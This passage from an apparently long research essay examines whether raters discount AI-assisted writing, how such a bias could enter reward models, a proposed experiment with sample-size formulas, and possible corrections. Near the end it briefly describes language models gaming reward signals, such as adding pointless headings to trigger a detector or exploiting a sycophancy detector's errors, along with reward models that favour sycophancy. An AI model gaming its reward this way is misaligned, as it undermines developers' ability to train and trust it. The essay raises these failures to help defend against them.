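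Reward models raise the same difficulty, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The models then scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models differed in the same way. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together, and a reward model built from Qwen still differed from both after that many.

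A reward model that marks down signs of AI might therefore have got that bias from its base model rather than from raters. A base model's bias toward AI-style text could also hide a real penalty in the labels, especially if the dataset is small.

Results from Lukassen and colleagues also show how hard it can be to trace a bias to its source. They tested decision models, which return probabilities, as Jev does, and are closely related to reward models. Two of these were built on Qwen3.8-27B. When a prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen itself changed about 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while the two decision models changed 26 and 27. The conversion had made them easier to sway, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the extra training or something else, such as decision models not writing an explanation.

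The most direct test would train two reward models from the same base model on the same pairs of responses, one using preferences from raters who saw authorship labels and the other using preferences from raters who didn't. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have compared base and trained models using authorship labels, so the claim that models picked up the bias from preference labels remains a guess.

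### Putting a disclosure in the response

Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model lowers its score when a response includes a sentence disclosing AI help. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) has the closest design. It adds sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical responses. The same method would work with "I wrote this with help from AI."

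Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their tests because a reward model typically scores each response alone, and five of their nine tests either changed the order of the two responses or referred to them by name. Putting a sentence inside the response would also avoid this problem, because the test wouldn't need a second response.

A lower score would still need careful interpretation, because any irrelevant sentence can change a verdict. In the tests on decision models, notes about an assistant's identity, such as its gender or religion, changed about as many verdicts as a neutral note calling it a software engineer.

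### Human labels, AI feedback and checkable rewards

If human raters mark down AI-assisted work, this matters for reward models only to the extent that developers still train on human comparisons. Lambert says it is unknown how much of the newest models' preference data comes from humans.

Preference training is also only one stage of a model's training. OLMo-2's developers, for example, followed it with rewards for answers that a computer could check, such as sums. These rewards can't include a credit discount, because they depend on whether the answer is correct and not on who produced it.

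AI feedback replaces the human rater's biases with those of an LLM judge. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge given no labels is more likely to favour AI-style text than to mark it down. But if a developer has a judge compare a human-written answer with a model's and labels each one, the judge could favour the human answer because of its label. A reward model trained on those verdicts could then learn to mark down signs of AI, even if no human rater did.

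## How to test for the discount and correct it

Nobody seems to have traced a judgement about credit from a rater to a reward model's scores. A single experiment could do this, mostly with methods from the label studies.

### An experiment that covers the whole chain

Suppose researchers pay people to answer everyday requests, such as explaining how a mortgage works. For each request, they pick two answers that raters choose about equally often in a blind comparison. New raters then compare the two answers in one of four versions:

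- No labels: raters learn nothing about how either answer came about.
- Unassisted: both answers carry a statement that the writer worked alone.
- Helped by AI: one answer carries a statement that the writer had help from an AI system, and the other that the writer worked alone.
- Helped by a person: the same, except that the help came from another person.

In the last two versions, a coin flip decides which answer gets the statement about help, so the statement can't be systematically paired with better writing. Some of the statements will be false, and the researchers should tell raters so afterwards. Raters in the version without labels shouldn't see any mention of AI. Haverals and Martin kept it out of both the instructions and the screen for their unlabelled group.

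Separate groups of raters each answer one question: which answer is better, whose writer deserves more credit, or whose writer should get more pay. The groups are separate because someone who has just set a writer's pay may still be thinking about what the writer deserves when judging the text. Some of the raters who judge quality also see a report from an independent checker who found both answers accurate, complete and equally clear.

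The table shows how often the answer with the AI-help label should win under each explanation.

| Explanation | Better | Better, with checker's report | More credit | More pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit discount on the text | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Quality inference | Under 50% | About 50% | Possibly under 50% | Possibly under 50% |
| Discount on the writer only | About 50% | About 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% |
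| No effect | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

Authenticity could also produce the pattern in the first row, so the version with human help is needed to separate the two explanations. A writer who had help from a colleague also did less of the work. If raters give that writer as little credit as the AI user but still choose the writer's answer half the time, lost credit can't explain why the AI-assisted answer loses. If both kinds of help reduce the writer's credit and the answer's win rate by similar amounts, lost credit becomes the best explanation.

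A reward model can't learn a discount from random labels, so the second stage needs labels that correlate with a feature of the text. The researchers could prepare each answer with and without numbered headings, and put the help label on the version with headings in 90% of pairs. They would then train a separate reward model on the quality judgements from each of the four versions, starting from the same base model each time, and have each model score new answers without labels.

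If raters take 0.28 off the answer with the AI-help label, as the Queneau experiment suggests, the reward model trained on the labelled version should weight headings about 0.22 lower than the model trained on the unlabelled version. A general liking for headings or a bias from the base model would affect both models, so neither can explain the difference. If raters show a discount but the weights are the same, the discount has not passed into the reward model.

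Scoring thousands of test answers doesn't make up for a shortage of human judgements, so the researchers should train each reward model several times on different samples of the judgements to see how much the weight for headings varies by chance.

### How many judgements it takes

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

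$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements in each group, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the win rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose human help leaves the win rate at 50% while AI help lowers it to 43.1%, the unrounded figure for a discount of 0.28. The formula then gives

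$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2500 + 0.2452)}{0.0691^2} \approx 813$$

or about 820 judgements per group with a little to spare. With four versions and three questions, the first stage needs about 9,840 judgements, plus those from raters who see the checker's report.

| Comparison | Win rates | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI help costs 0.28, human help nothing | 43.1% and 50% | About 820 |
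| Effect half as large | 46.5% and 50% | About 3,200 |
| AI label on one answer, then on the other | 43.1% and 56.9% | About 200 |

The last comparison is the same as the one between true and swapped labels in earlier experiments. Moving the label from one answer to the other doubles the gap, so detecting it takes a quarter as many judgements. The coin flip provides this comparison within the AI-help group, where about 400 judgements in total would show whether the label matters. The larger groups are for testing whether raters mark down AI help more than human help.

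Even 820 may be too few. Naqvi and colleagues warn that published effects tend to be overestimates, and recommend planning around the lower end of the confidence interval. For the Queneau experiment, that lower end is 0.19, which requires about 1,750 judgements per group. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, argues that comparisons between language models are often inconclusive because they use too few judgements, rather than because the models are equally good.

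The same caution applies to *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a preregistered experiment that found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings of very short stories. The 254 participants each read a story labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. If the groups were about equal, each had some 85 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. A smaller penalty could easily have gone undetected.

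These sample sizes are also large enough only if every judgement is independent. A rater who dislikes AI help will tend to reject the labelled answer repeatedly, so 20 judgements from that rater provide less information than one judgement from each of 20 raters. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater.

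If $\rho$ is 0.05, collecting five judgements per rater raises the required total from 820 judgements to about 980, with nearly 200 raters. Collecting twenty per rater requires only 80 raters but raises the total to about 1,600. The 0.05 is only illustrative, so a pilot should estimate the correlation first.

Judgements of the same pair can also be correlated, because one answer may be clearly better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged each pair of stories, and the correlation within pairs was 0.03 for overall preference. That alone would raise the number of judgements required by 18%. The study accounted for both kinds of correlation with a statistical model that lets raters and pairs each have their own tendencies, and the experiment on credit could do the same.

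### Setting the thresholds in advance

Researchers should decide beforehand what would count as a discount, because with four versions, three questions and many possible signs of AI help, they could easily find some difference by chance and then invent an explanation for it.

The audit framework by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk is a useful model for this, although it is a proposal without results and concerns stress on raters, not credit. It would test whether language models respond to distressed users in ways that strained raters might favour, such as validating the users' feelings at once and delaying advice. The plan uses 200 prompts and three versions of one model from successive stages of training.

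Under the framework, researchers first check whether their measures are reliable. For categories, such as whether a sentence offers validation, agreement with an independent set of annotations must exceed 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For continuous measures, the corresponding correlation must exceed 0.7. Researchers drop measures that fail before the main analysis. Differences between models then count only if they exceed 0.3 standard deviations and remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Researchers must also commit to their statistical models and planned comparisons before collecting data.

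An experiment on credit could use the same procedure to decide which features count as signs of AI help, but it shouldn't copy the 0.3 threshold. A discount of 0.28 in log-odds is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the one in the Queneau experiment would fall below the threshold. A better threshold would be the smallest discount that noticeably changes what a trained language model writes.

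Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also accept that their pilot can't show that raters caused any pattern it finds in models. Showing this would take data on the raters themselves or a controlled experiment. Tracing a model's discount for lack of credit back to raters would take the same kind of evidence.

### Hiding the source or telling raters to ignore it

Nobody seems to have tested any correction on a credit discount, so we can judge each one only by its logic and by results for other biases.

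The easiest correction is to hide who or what produced each response. Raters then can't react to an explicit label, but they can still guess the source. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing recognised 92.7% of AI-generated articles and mistook 3.3% of human ones for AI. Four people without that experience did little better than chance and tended to attribute any neutral prose to AI. Hiding the source may therefore fail most often with raters who know chatbots well, as many professional raters presumably do. The remaining guesses, right or wrong, also produce the part of the discount that a reward model can learn.

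People's guesses about authorship also correlate with how much they like the work. In Chen (2026), *Beauty Is Human*, 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human and named a favourite. For every picture, those who chose it as their favourite were more likely to think a human had made it. Readers in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) liked AI-generated Czech poems more than human ones on average, but gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated. Neither result shows the direction of causation, since people may dislike work they think is AI-generated or assume that work they dislike came from AI.

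When both responses came from AI, telling raters so is better than saying nothing, because it gives them less reason to guess that only one did.

Developers can also tell raters to judge only the text, which adds just one line to the guidelines. The fiction experiments by Raj and colleagues suggest this may have little effect, and some raters might overcompensate by favouring AI-assisted answers to be fair. The proposed experiment could test for both problems by giving the instruction to half of the quality raters.

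### Recording the source

A developer who knows which responses raters believed were AI-assisted can estimate the discount separately from quality. The Bradley–Terry model then gets an extra term:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) - d(s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a response labelled as AI-assisted and 0 for any other, and $d$ is the discount. Training the reward model estimates both $d$ and the scores, $r$. The developer then drops $d$ and uses only $r$ to train the language model.

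This works only if some responses have the label without the style, or the style without the label. Suppose every AI-assisted response has numbered headings, no other response does, and the AI-assisted ones win 43% of the time. The total effect is −0.28 in log-odds, but we can't tell how much of it comes from the label and how much from the headings. Assigning labels at random on a small share of the pairs would separate the two. Detecting an effect of that size takes only about 400 judgements.

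Using one value of $d$ for all raters will overcorrect for those who don't care about AI and undercorrect for those who hate it. The correction also removes what raters infer about quality from the use of AI, and some of those inferences may be justified when raters can't check the facts.

The hardest part is probably getting honest records. A contractor who admits to using a chatbot may lose the payment or the account, so developers who want accurate records would have to stop punishing people for admitting it.

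### Why the text can't replace a record

Estimating AI help from the finished text is unreliable, especially when AI only edited it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human, AI-generated and AI-edited texts on 14 features of style. These features generally identified AI-generated text with over 90% accuracy, although accuracy fell to 79% for one model. They were much worse at distinguishing AI-edited text from human text, because editing left partly different traces rather than a weaker version of the same ones.

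Neural detectors recognised editing better, and *MixDetect* (2026) aims to measure it word by word. But even a perfect count of the words AI changed wouldn't show who thought of the argument, which matters a great deal for credit.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) examines a method that also uses the writer's prompt. It measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model with and without the prompt. If the prompt reduces this measure from 100 units to 40, the method attributes 60% of the text to the person. In an earlier test, the method's scores agreed with 96% of people's judgements about which of two texts had the larger human contribution.

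The researchers inflated the method's estimate of the human contribution by asking a model to copy eight random codes into a news article. A code such as "PX-7A9-A11" is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so the method gives the person a lot of credit for it even though it adds nothing to the story. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the method had the full prompt and 15% when it had only the visible request without the codes.

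A better score still couldn't show whether a person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another chatbot. Suppose the person contributed 60% in the first case and nothing in the second. The prompt and the article are identical, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate both times. The best estimate is 30%, which is off by 30 points in both cases. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an error of half the contribution in question is unavoidable.

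The proof allows for good estimates on average, where people work in predictable ways. But certainty about a particular text requires evidence of how someone produced it, such as a revision history. Even that evidence isn't quite enough to correct preference labels, because the discount depends on how the rater believed the text was produced, rather than how it actually was.

### Correcting the reward

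A developer who can't fix the labels can try to adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for sycophancy that is just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. They call the correction minimal because, of all the trained models that meet this condition, theirs stays closest to the one that ordinary training would produce.

The same mathematics could stop training from making signs of AI help rarer, by penalising responses without them. The penalty would be

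$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for responses without and with the signs. If the ratio is below 1, there is nothing to correct and the penalty is zero. In the earlier worked example, where raters took 0.28 off every response with a stock phrase, the penalty is 0.28. The phrase would then stay in 50% of responses instead of falling to 6%.

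That result also shows the penalty's main weakness, since users may be glad to see the phrase disappear. The penalty preserves the starting share whatever the reason for the change, including an improvement in quality or a dislike of the style unrelated to credit. A developer would first have to know how much of the change comes from credit.

The correction also needs a program that detects signs of AI help throughout training. A language model could learn to trigger the detector by adding pointless headings. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model could similarly exploit errors in a detector of agreement. They haven't tested their minimal correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy.

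Another option is to alter the reward model itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated, for example, long answers from short ones, and then removed it. This method needs little data and no retraining. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but was less effective against sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles. A discount on AI style seems closer to these last two biases.

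Their results also show that a correction can go too far. Developers had trained several recent reward models on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers. Some of these models penalised length so much that they could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Rubric-based rewards restrict what the reward model can learn. Gaebler and colleagues drew the 89 criteria in their gender experiment from a list of 329 based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Developers can inspect the weights. In one case, the researchers found that a reward favoured sycophancy, which the principles discourage, and they could then correct that weight.

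They also tried constraining the signs of the weights, so that desirable behaviour could never lower the reward and undesirable behaviour could never raise it. If raters mark down clearly organised answers because they look AI-written, an unconstrained reward could end up penalising clear organisation. The constraint prevents that penalty, but the weight on organisation can still fall to zero, so the discount could still remove the reward for it. In the gender experiment, the constraint made little difference because the unconstrained rubric already kept out most of the bias.

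The method requires a long list of criteria and a lot of scoring. Developers can't directly control anything the list omits, and the scoring model may itself be biased toward AI-style text. The researchers tested the method only by choosing among responses written in advance, so it isn't clear how well it works when a language model can learn to exploit the scores during training.
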